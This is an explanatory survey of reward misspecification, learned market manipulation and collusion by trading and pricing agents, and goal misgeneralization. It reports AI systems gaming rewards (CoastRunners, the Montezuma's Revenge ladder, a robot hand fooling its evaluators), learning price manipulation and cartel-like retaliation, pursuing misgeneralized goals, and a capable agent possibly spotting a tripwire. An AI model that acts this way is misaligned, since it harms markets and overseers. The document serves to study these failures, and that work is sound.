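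In each state the agent can choose "move" or "stay". Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the agent usually spends a long time there. From the instrumental goal, "move" takes the agent straight to the terminal goal and "stay" keeps it where it is.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental goal and one in the terminal goal. Its average reward is (−1 + 100) / 102, or about 0.97 per step. This is the best policy. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of −1 per step.

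Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of M/20, here 5, at the instrumental goal. The policy that always moves gets an average proxy reward of (5 + 100) / 102, or about 1.03 per step, while the policy that stays at the instrumental goal gets 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy ends up with the worst policy available, even though the proxy gives twenty times as much reward for the end as for the means. In this environment, staying gets more proxy reward than always moving whenever the average wait in the common state exceeds 19 steps.

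The bonus of 5 isn't an odd choice of number. Someone standing at the instrumental goal is one step from 100 points, so the state's value, meaning the reward one can look forward to from there, is high. It exceeds the common state's by about 97. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from a change of scale or a constant,

proxy = (1 − β) · reward + β · value

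With β = 0.05, the instrumental goal gets about 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97 = 3.9 and the terminal goal about 100, both measured from the common state. Although that mixture is 95% correct, it still makes staying the best policy by a wide margin. They proved that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, maximising the proxy produces the worst policy once M is large enough and ε small enough.

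A similar error can occur when a program learns the reward function from human choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. The standard method of learning from comparisons assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the reward it contained, but people also judge it by where it leads. Marklund and colleagues showed that if people compare single steps in this way, the method recovers the value of each state instead of its reward. In the three-state environment with ε = 0.01, this produces the worst policy for any M above about 1.01.

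Their theorems about the worst policy apply only to the three-state environment, and they expect that real learned rewards won't fit their formula exactly, but they cite a similar case from a real game. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The game meets the two conditions that make the three-state example go wrong. The agent can't return to the end state, because the level is over, but it can stay at the means, the ladder, indefinitely.

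A potential-based bonus also rewards an agent for reaching promising states, but it does not cause this harm because the agent loses the bonus when it leaves and gains nothing by staying. In the three-state example and on the ladder, the agent collects the reward again at every step.

### Tasks that no simple reward expresses

A designer may know exactly what they want and still be unable to express it as a standard reward function, even when the goal isn't risk-sensitive. Such a function, also called a Markov reward, does not depend on what the agent did earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that Markov rewards can't always pick out the policies a designer finds acceptable.

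One of their examples is close to the logical "exclusive or". Suppose an agent visits two rooms in turn, whatever it does, and in each room it presses a left or a right button. The designer wants it to use each button in exactly one room. Left-right and right-left are both fine, while left-left and right-right are both wrong. Write L₁ for everything that pressing left in room 1 adds to the return, and so on. Then

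(L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂) = (L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂)

The two good policies always have the same combined return as the two bad ones, so no reward can make both good policies score higher than both bad ones. The same problem arises on a grid when the task is to keep moving in any one of the four directions. Whether a step north is right depends on what the agent does in other squares, and the reward can't take that into account.

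Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function for a given small environment, or shows that none exists. They drew sets of acceptable policies at random, and in nearly every kind of environment they tried, some sets had no such function. Sets of very different policies were the hardest to express with a reward function. They also found tasks for which a suitable reward function exists in each of several environments, but no single function works in all of them.

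This matters more for some tasks than others. If any direction will do, the designer can reward moving north, or add the agent's previous direction to its observation and reward repeating that direction. These workarounds are easy on a grid, where the designer can see the problem. It may be much less obvious what information the reward needs for a task such as "be fair to all the applicants", where the right decision in one case depends on decisions in others.

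### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and its remedies

Researchers treated most of the cases above as isolated curiosities until they began to see them as instances of general problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did the most to organise the subject. Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published it in the same year as the CoastRunners post. It focuses on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, in systems that engineers could already build, rather than on speculation about superintelligence.

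"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five kinds of accident by their source, using a cleaning robot as an example. A designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects or reward hacking. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. The right objective may be impractical to check often, so the agent learns from a substitute that is easier to check, and the robot might throw away a stray phone. Or the objective may be fine and the trouble comes from learning, because the agent explores dangerously or meets situations unlike those in training. The robot might put a wet mop in an electrical socket, or use office methods on a factory floor.

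Amodei and colleagues explain why simply penalising changes to the environment is a poor way to prevent side effects. A robot that loses reward whenever the room differs from its starting state will also resist changes that other people make. The penalty could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box could be dangerous.

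"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers ten remedies for reward hacking and calls them preliminary. One is careful engineering, including formal checks of the reward code. This guards against bugs, but the lagoon in CoastRunners was not a bug. Another is to cap the reward. A cap on each step would not affect the loop worked out above, since each bonus is already smaller than the prize for finishing. A cap on the total would remove the loop's advantage, but the agent could still reach the cap by looping.

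*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also proposed combining several rewards, because an agent should find it harder to exploit all of them together. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues limits what averaging can achieve, since an average of reward functions is also a reward function. Taking the lowest of several returns avoids that limit, but the 2016 paper's own objection still applies, that some bad behaviour may score well on every measure. The paper also suggested hiding from the agent how the training process computes its reward. This might stop an agent that plans a hack, but a policy-gradient agent can find one by trial and error without any information about the reward function.

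Two of the ten remedies mainly concern reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the reward process itself. One rewards the agent for the future states it plans, and the other makes it indifferent to certain variables. The tripwire is a different kind of remedy, in which designers deliberately leave a weakness in the system and stop the agent if it exploits that weakness. Amodei and colleagues admit that this detects hacking but does not solve it, and that a capable agent might recognise the trap.

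The remaining three approaches concern learned reward functions. Designers can train the reward function beforehand so that the agent can't influence it, but then the function can't improve. They can harden it against inputs that fool neural networks, which addresses only some kinds of reward hacking. Or they can make the reward function an agent too, one that searches for behaviour that scores highly but that people would rate poorly. This works only if the checking agent is in some sense more powerful than the one it checks.

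The most widely adopted proposal is to train a model to predict the reward from a limited number of human judgements, much as developers now do for chatbots. It came from the paper's discussion of objectives that are hard to evaluate. Developers don't have to write a formula for what they want, and new judgements can correct the agent when it exploits a mistake in the model. But the robot hand learned to fool its human evaluators, and the agent in Montezuma's Revenge got stuck on a ladder because of a learned reward. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues judged specification gaming far from solved. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before anyone relies on it.

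## What do agents trained on market profit learn to do?

The CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon because points were only a stand-in for winning the race. Profit measures what a trading firm wants more directly, and the firm can calculate it exactly from its accounts without having to judge the agent's behaviour. But profit leaves out whether the trades were legal, how much they harmed other people, and how they made money. A dollar earned by distorting prices counts the same as a dollar earned by forecasting them well, so the reward is still misspecified for a firm that wants only lawful profit.

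Spoofing is a way of distorting prices that regulators treat as illegal. A trader who wants to buy cheaply places a large sell order that they intend to cancel. Other traders lower their prices in response to the apparent supply, and the spoofer then cancels the order and buys. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) modelled a trader trying to grow a portfolio as fast as possible. In their simulation, which used American share indexes from 1995, manipulation made more money than honest trading. But they had included spoofing among the available actions and specified how the market would react to it. Their model shows why spoofing can be profitable, but it doesn't test whether an agent would come up with a manipulation by itself.

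### Profiting from one's own effect on the price

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) gave an agent only the ability to buy and sell. The agent is the sole trader in a simulated market with one asset, and it makes 21 trades in a row. It starts with none of the asset and must end with none, a condition called a round trip. The price has no trend of its own, so any average profit has to come from the effect of the agent's orders on the price.

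An order of size v permanently moves the market price by θv^δ, up for a purchase and down for a sale. It also has a temporary cost of κv per unit, because a large buyer pays a little more than the market price and a large seller gets a little less. Each step adds random noise with standard deviation σ, the volatility. The researchers set δ to 0.1, θ to 0.0001 and κ to 0.0003.

With δ at 0.1, the size of an order hardly matters to its permanent effect. Doubling an order moves the price only 7% further, since 2^0.1 is about 1.07. A trader can therefore buy slowly, pushing the price up at many steps, and sell quickly, pushing it down at only a few. If the trader buys α at each of the first n steps and sells at an even pace over the remaining T − n, the expected profit is

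Aα^(1+δ) − Bα²

A = (nθ/2) · [(n + 1) − (T − n − 1) · (n/(T − n))^δ]

B = κ · [n + n²/(T − n)]

The first term is the gain from moving the price and the second is the temporary cost. Tsaknaki and colleagues show that the best buying speed is

α = ((1 + δ)A / 2B)^(1/(1−δ))

If the trader buys for 14 steps and sells for 7, A is about 0.0060 and B is 0.0126, so the trader should buy 0.226 at each step, 3.16 in all, and then sell 0.451 at each step. The purchases raise the price by 0.00121 in total, and the sales lower it by only 0.00065. On average the trader buys at 0.00056 above the starting price and sells at 0.00093 above it. On 3.16 units, that margin earns about 0.0012, or about 0.0005 after temporary costs.

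The best plan with two speeds buys for 18 steps and sells for 3, which earns about 0.0010. This profit is possible only because the price impact is uneven. If the permanent effect were proportional to the size of the order, the effects of the purchases and sales would cancel out, and the 14-and-7 plan would lose about 0.0005.

The agent was given none of this information. It used a method called deep deterministic policy gradient, in which one network picks the exact size of each trade and a critic estimates the return. The first network received only the time, the price and the amount held, and random noise was added to its trades so that the agent would explore. After 500 practice rounds, the agent bought at each of the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last step.

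Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the agent with a method that had the correct equations but had to estimate δ, θ and κ from simulated orders. The table gives the average profit per round in units of 0.0001, measured on 1,000 fresh rounds at each volatility.

| Volatility σ | Trained agent | Correct equations, 500 orders | Correct equations, 5,000 orders | Best two-speed plan, parameters known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
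| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 32 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 13 |

At high volatility, no method made a reliable profit. The agent's average of 11 could be luck, because its standard error is about 14. At medium volatility, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit, while the method with the correct equations lost heavily when it estimated their parameters from 500 orders, because it put δ at 0.79 instead of 0.1. At low volatility, that method earned more than twice as much as the agent with estimates from 5,000 orders, but its losses were still ruinous with estimates from 500.

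However, the reward that taught the agent in the table to buy first was not its profit. At each step the agent received the price times the quantity it bought, minus the temporary cost, so a purchase counted as income. When the researchers flipped the sign of the first term to make the reward match the cash coming in, the agent learned to sell first and buy back later, which earns the same expected profit in this market. The agent in the table still made money by manipulating the price, but the experiment is weaker evidence about what a pure profit reward would teach.

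### High prices without an agreement

A profit reward also does not include effects on customers and competitors. Firms in a cartel keep prices high to share the profit a monopolist would earn. Competition law targets agreements between people, and it may not cover tacit collusion, in which firms arrive at a similar result without an agreement.

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple learning programs can do this. In each period, two programs set prices for similar products, and customers drift towards the cheaper one. Each unit costs 1 to supply. In a Nash equilibrium, where each firm charges the price that is best for it given the other's price, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn about 50% more. Researchers place prices on an index that is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price.

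Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for every price in every situation. The program usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the estimate for the price it chose after seeing the profit. Tran and Yu (2026) reran the experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and got an average price index of 0.73. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own by 1.3 times as much in the next period, and the first program lost money overall. The programs had no way to communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

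Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied the question in financial markets, using programs that act for traders who know something about an asset's true value. Competition would make these traders buy and sell aggressively until the price revealed most of what they knew. The programs learned to trade less aggressively, which kept the price less informative and profits high. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes two mechanisms in their work. One is the threat of retaliation, which works only when prices do not reveal too much and the informed traders' advantage is not too large. The other is a shared learning bias, which the literature calls "artificial stupidity".

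The bias arises because an aggressive order sometimes meets an unlucky swing in the price. The program then lowers its estimate for that order and stops choosing it, so the estimate is never corrected. Tran and Yu reproduced the effect with Q-learning traders, which moved 86% of the way from the competitive outcome to the cartel outcome. When one trader was made to trade more aggressively, the others did not respond. Traders that valued only the current period's profit, and so could not be deterred by future retaliation, traded even less aggressively. The effect disappeared when the researchers also updated the estimates for orders that the program had not placed.

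Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic collusion is strategy and how much is an artefact of learning. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026) reviews the dispute. Some economists read the retaliation in Calvano's experiment as a real reward-and-punishment scheme. Others attribute the high prices to programs that explore too little or stop learning too early, and point out that high prices can appear even among programs that have no memory and give no weight to future profit.

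How the programs respond to a price *rise* gives the sceptics some support. A cartel has no reason to punish a firm for raising its price, yet Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that Q-learning programs also start price wars after a rise, and Tran and Yu got the same result. However, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports a learner that lowers its price after a rival's cut and generally raises it after a rival's rise. The dispute matters for regulators because breaking up an enforced cartel takes different remedies from correcting programs that misread their market.

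### Forcing one firm to cheat

Prices alone can't show whether the agents are colluding. A cartel holds together only if cheating is unprofitable, and when nobody cheats, an observer can't see what would happen to a cheater. Tran and Yu test this by making one firm cheat. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and all future random draws. In one copy they force a firm to cut its price for a single period, then they let both copies run, so any difference between them comes from the cut.

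Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the test forces one to cut its price to 1.63. The response is how much the other firm cuts its price in the next period, per unit of the forced cut, so it is 1 if that firm also charges 1.63 and 0 if it stays at 1.81. A firm maximising only its current profit would have a response of roughly 0.4, so the test counts a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the forced cut loses money. The test flagged the Q-learning programs, and it also flagged language models that the researchers had told to retaliate.

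Tran and Yu then used the test on small language models they had trained with reinforcement learning. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 0.6 billion weights. Its prompt described the market in plain words, listed the last eight periods and asked for the highest total profit. It did not mention collusion or punishment. They trained the model using a policy gradient with a discount factor of 0.9, subtracting the average result of eight parallel sessions instead of using a critic. Before training, the model charged far more than a monopolist would, with a price index of 13.1, and earned 13% of the Nash profit.

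The reward was the firm's own profit in every run, but the training partner varied:

- a copy of the same model (self-play)
- a price-matching rival that always charges whatever the agent charged in the period before, a rule called tit-for-tat
- a cheating rival that charges the monopoly price but, in about half of the periods, cuts it by 10–25%

After training, the researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself and ran the test. The table shows results for the first seed (a run with its own random draws), except in the last column, which covers all seeds. Profits are multiples of the Nash profit, and the gain from a cut is measured over nine periods in units of one period's Nash profit.

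| Training partner | Price index | Profit | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut | Seeds that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 | None |
| Price-matching rival | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 | 0 of 3 |
| Cheating rival | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 | 4 of 9 |

In self-play, the model learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the Nash markup of 0.47, and to ignore the other firm. When the researchers multiplied every amount of money in the market by ten, the Nash markup rose to 4.73, but the model still added 0.50 and earned 11% of the Nash profit. The model was pursuing a fixed markup that had been profitable in training, since a policy that pursued profit would have adjusted its price.

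The agents from the other two kinds of training learned different things, although both charge about 2.00, twice their cost, and earn almost the same profit. The agent that trained with the price-matching rival learned only not to cut its own price. Its rival never cut first, so it never learned how to respond to a cut, and when it meets a copy of itself, either firm could cheat without being punished. The agent that trained with the cheating rival learned to copy its rival's last price. When the researchers put one agent of each kind in the same market, prices again settled at twice the cost, and the test correctly identified which agent was enforcing them.

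### Why the enforcement is thin

When two rival firms both charge 2.00, each earns about 0.333 a period. If one cuts its price to 1.80 for one period, it takes customers from the other and earns 0.421, a gain of 0.088. If the other then copies the 1.80 while the first returns to 2.00, the first earns 0.237, which is 0.097 less than it earned before the cut. Copying therefore makes the cut slightly unprofitable.

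This is why a 10% cut is close to the threshold and the results differ across seeds. The cut lost money in four of the nine seeds, though only narrowly in two of them. It paid in three, because the two copies took turns charging the lower price and the firm that had cheated was the cheaper one in every other period. In the other two, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below, so there was no cartel left to enforce. Cuts of up to 5% paid even when the other copy matched them, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and a small cut brings the firms closer to it. Cuts of 20% lost money.

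Copying the cheating rival's price was immediately profitable, but it did not deter that rival, which went back to the monopoly price whether or not the agent responded. The agents had therefore not learned to enforce anything as a strategy. Copying does discourage larger cuts by a copy of the agent, which the agent might meet if competitors used the same model, and by the agent that trained with the price-matching rival. Training the enforcing agent further in self-play did not strengthen the habit. All eight parallel sessions gave the same profit, so the multiplier on the update was zero, and the weights changed only because of a small bonus that the training program gives for varied choices. After 50 more rounds of updates, the response to a cut faded sooner and a 10% cut was profitable again.

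### What the agents never tried

No language model learned to deter the cheating rival with a price war. If the agent answered a cheat with a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the rival's reduced price, the rival stopped cheating for ten periods. The price war cost the agent about a quarter of one period's Nash profit, but a policy that used it would have earned 5% more over a session than one that matched the rival's cuts.

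The agents didn't learn to answer a cheat with a price war because they almost never tried it. Each of the nine seeds started a war between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers to a cheat. Larger models didn't do so more often, as four untrained models of up to 32 billion weights started a war twice in 31,543 answers. Matching is much easier for a language model to discover by chance, because the price to copy is already in the prompt. When Tran and Yu added a line with a price low enough for a war, most of the trained agents charged that price from the start, without waiting for the rival to cheat.

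The researchers tested whether exploration was the obstacle by replacing one in ten of the agent's answers to a cheat with a price war and updating the weights as if the agent had chosen it. All four seeds then learned to start wars, in 30–58% of their own answers. When the forced wars took place but did not affect the weights, the agent did not learn to start wars. In three of the four seeds, the agents started wars only in situations like those in training, either after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. After a cut from the price at which two copies of the agent settled, they only matched the cut.

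Q-learning programs, which try prices at random, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models. With roughly as much experience as the language models had, they found it in only one of 50 runs. All these agents had the same profit reward, but what they learned depended on which rivals they met and which prices they happened to try.

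### Trading agents and noise

The same approach gives mixed results for trading. In Tran and Yu's simulated asset market, language models in self-play learned to place an order equal to the asset's value stated in the prompt. In a market with a large volume of random trading, this gave an index of 1.18, which looked like a full cartel. With half that volume, it gave an index of −1.62, far more competitive than Nash. The agents didn't respond to a forced deviation, and an agent trading alone placed orders the same way.

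Other agents did respond. In Lillo and Macrì's experiment, two agents that each sell a large holding of the same asset learned to sell at a lower cost than in the Nash equilibrium. If both sell steadily, they avoid driving the price down against each other, but each can gain by selling early, while the price is still high. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, studied what keeps agents from doing this. They trained ten pairs of agents that could see the history of prices and of their own trades, and then forced one agent in each pair to make the first trade of a profitable deviation.

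In all ten pairs, the other agent sold more over the next four steps, which lowered the price while the first agent still had most of its holding to sell. The deviation was no longer profitable in any of the 10,000 paired comparisons. Other selling schedules would have earned the responding agent more and hurt its rival less, so its response is harder to explain as ordinary pursuit of immediate profit. The deviation had also become rarer late in training, as one would expect if the retaliation discouraged it.

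Noise probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Koulouris and Campajola set the random movement of the price almost to zero, so an agent can infer from the price exactly what its rival has just sold. In Tran and Yu's market, a trader who breaks a cartel typically shifts total orders by about a quarter of the standard deviation of the random ones, so a rival that sees only the total can hardly tell cheating from chance. Even the language models that the researchers had told to punish cheating reacted to noise and missed the real deviations when they saw only the total. When Tran and Yu cut the noise to a tenth for their Q-learning traders, the traders did respond to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

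### From simulated to real markets

By one estimate, algorithms carried out about 92% of foreign currency trading in 2019. Most of the experiments above have little bearing on current algorithmic trading, which has mainly automated the execution of decisions that people made. Programs that learn to make the decisions themselves are newer, and so far the evidence about what they learn when trained on profit comes from small simulated markets.

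There are reasons to doubt that some of the simulations apply to real markets. Tsaknaki and colleagues took their highest volatility from Microsoft's share price in 2018 and matched the impact coefficients to records of real large orders. At that volatility, the most realistic of the three levels tested, no method made a reliable profit from manipulation. Judging by the spread of the agent's results there, a trader with an average profit of 0.0005 would need around 30,000 round trips before that profit could be clearly distinguished from zero. The same noise makes the profit hard for a learning agent to detect. The simulated market also has no other traders who might notice the pattern and trade against it.

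The results for pricing agents are also fragile. Enforcement appeared in four of nine seeds, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 14% and 79%. When the currency unit was changed, two of the seven high-priced pairs no longer charged high prices. When Tran and Yu made the rival cheat more often, the agents dropped to the Nash price.

Larger models that are prompted but not trained in the market may behave differently. GPT-5.2 matched a forced price cut in full, as an enforcing firm would, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Price wars or retaliation appeared in the written reasoning of 46% of its responses, compared with up to 16% for open models, which never retaliated. A company that reads its agents' notes for signs of collusion could therefore be misled in either direction.

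A regulator could not easily repeat Tran and Yu's test on a deployed agent, because the test needs a copy of both the agent and its market. Tran and Yu suggest using a replica of the market, or comparing similar markets where a firm has deviated in some but not in others. Real markets may also have a risk that these two-agent simulations leave out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that markets can produce sensible prices even when traders are naive, as long as the traders' mistakes are independent. If many firms train on similar data or run the same underlying model, their agents may all make the same mistake at once.

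## Can an agent learn the wrong goal from a correct reward?

The language model in the pricing experiments that learned a fixed markup did so even though its reward was always the firm's exact profit. A better reward function would not have prevented the mistake, because charging a fixed markup and pursuing profit led to nearly the same prices in training.

Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its reward expressed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks.

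### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun, a platform game unrelated to the boat race CoastRunners. The agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. The game generates many different layouts, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

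In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved it to a random reachable spot. The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, avoiding enemies on the way.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by chance, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy would touch an invisible coin. Their agent touched the visible coin more often than that, which suggests that the coin influenced it somewhat. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind, and their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

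When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and raising that percentage reduced the failure further.

Researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In a variation, the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The mouse found misplaced cheese more often as this region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was so large that going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese even in training.

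In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on position. The researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). It followed colour over shape, although the reward had never favoured either. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared more about the colour or the shape.

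The last game had keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, and picking up a key earned nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Designers can turn a means into an end by rewarding it, but this agent learned to pursue keys as an end even though the reward was correct.

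### What the critic valued

Researchers can look for an agent's goal in its critic, the network that predicts the return. Langosco and colleagues gave the CoinRun critic 950 screens from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference.

The policy had learned a different goal from the critic's proxy. The researchers changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could run through it. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so a policy that shared the critic's proxy would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right.

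The reward was for coins, the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, and the policy moved the agent right. In training, all three led to the same place. Inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have given a wrong prediction of its behaviour, even though the critic had helped to train the policy.

### Following a guide the wrong way

Shah and colleagues collected examples from a wider range of systems. In one, an agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training a second bot, the expert, sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order after the expert left.

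The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing reward, ending up far below a random policy. Its observations included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. The agent had never been rewarded for following itself, but it was also trained to predict the other bot's position, which may have made it easier to learn to follow the bot.

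Shah and colleagues built another example on a grid with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. A shield earns nothing, but it destroys the next monster that hits the agent. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always around, and then played 200-step games. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters early on, which makes shields useless. This agent kept collecting shields anyway and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on 100-step games had seen what happens after the monsters are gone, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games.

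The agent's own progress can also cause the distribution shift. In one game, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

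The last of these examples did not involve reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, a prompt containing ten sample conversations about sums with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6. The model was supposed to ask for the unknown values before answering. It performed well on sums with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

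### Two definitions

All these examples rely on someone deciding that an agent has a goal, and the two groups of researchers decide this differently.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what the agent did. Under one, it behaved like an agent, choosing its moves to earn some reward function R. Under the other it behaved like a device that follows a fixed rule d. Each explanation gives a probability to the path τ that the agent took, averaged over all the candidate rewards or rules:

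p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the prior weight that the researchers give to each candidate before they see any behaviour. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward in the new situation is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

In calculations for a small grid, a policy that walked to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorised one route, and wandered at random when it started from a different square, had a 7% probability.

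Shah and colleagues use no priors and define a goal as a task that the model performs well in a given setting. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model's behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal and not the intended one. The model must also be capable of the intended task there, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would quickly get it to do the task. The definition applies to any learning method and doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally.

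The capability condition can change whether a behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization. The mouse might go to the corner because it can't recognise cheese anywhere else, and would need long retraining to learn to. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the mouse walks purposefully to the wrong place, but a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

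Both definitions have practical problems. Langosco and colleagues say that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments. They did the calculation only on the grid, so the claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal is based on ordinary judgement, backed by tests like the permeable wall. Shah and colleagues call their notion of capability provisional and give no threshold for "quickly".

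### Incompetence, bad rewards and learned search

When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is incompetence, and it is fairly harmless, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in that game. The agent does much more damage when it follows the anti-expert, because its skills still work.

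The difference also affects which improvements help. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans as PlaNet does, using learned models of what will happen and of the reward. Improving its model of what will happen normally makes the agent more competent in new environments. But if its reward model is wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

One can tell goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification by the agent's score. The boat circling its lagoon in CoastRunners had a misspecified reward and scored higher than human players, whereas the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin learned the wrong goal and scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

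We can't use the score to tell whether an agent learned the wrong goal when nobody knows what the training rewarded. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had trained mostly on harmless questions, for which informative answers were always good, and kept giving such answers when the questions were harmful. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. If they also preferred informative answers when the questions were harmful, the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings in such cases were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

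People often discuss goal misgeneralization together with mesa-optimisation, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A training program is an optimiser because it searches through settings of a network's weights. If the network it trains also searches in this way, for example by comparing plans, it is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is Greek for "below"). Its objective, the mesa-objective, is whatever led to good performance in training, and it may differ from the reward.

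By this definition, behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching, not the cap. One could in principle find an objective that fits the cap's behaviour perfectly, but it would amount to "behave like a bottle cap", which predicts nothing.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a maze in which all the doors are red during training and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In a later maze, the doors are blue and there are red objects that aren't doors. An agent might go to a blue door or to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the general problem of making a mesa-objective match the reward, and "outer alignment" for the problem of making the reward match what people want.

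The CoinRun agent could fail this way without doing any search, if its network links most screens to moving right. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. They add that a network could search for ways to achieve the correct goal but choose unacceptable ones, so neither goal misgeneralisation nor mesa-optimisation implies the other. Shah and colleagues classify mesa-optimisation as a type of goal misgeneralisation, but this holds only if we exclude mesa-optimisers with the right objective.

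Hubinger and colleagues expect a network that picks actions by searching to keep its objective more reliably when conditions change than one that does not. They assume that search leads to coherent goals, but they admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### How weakly reward selects a goal

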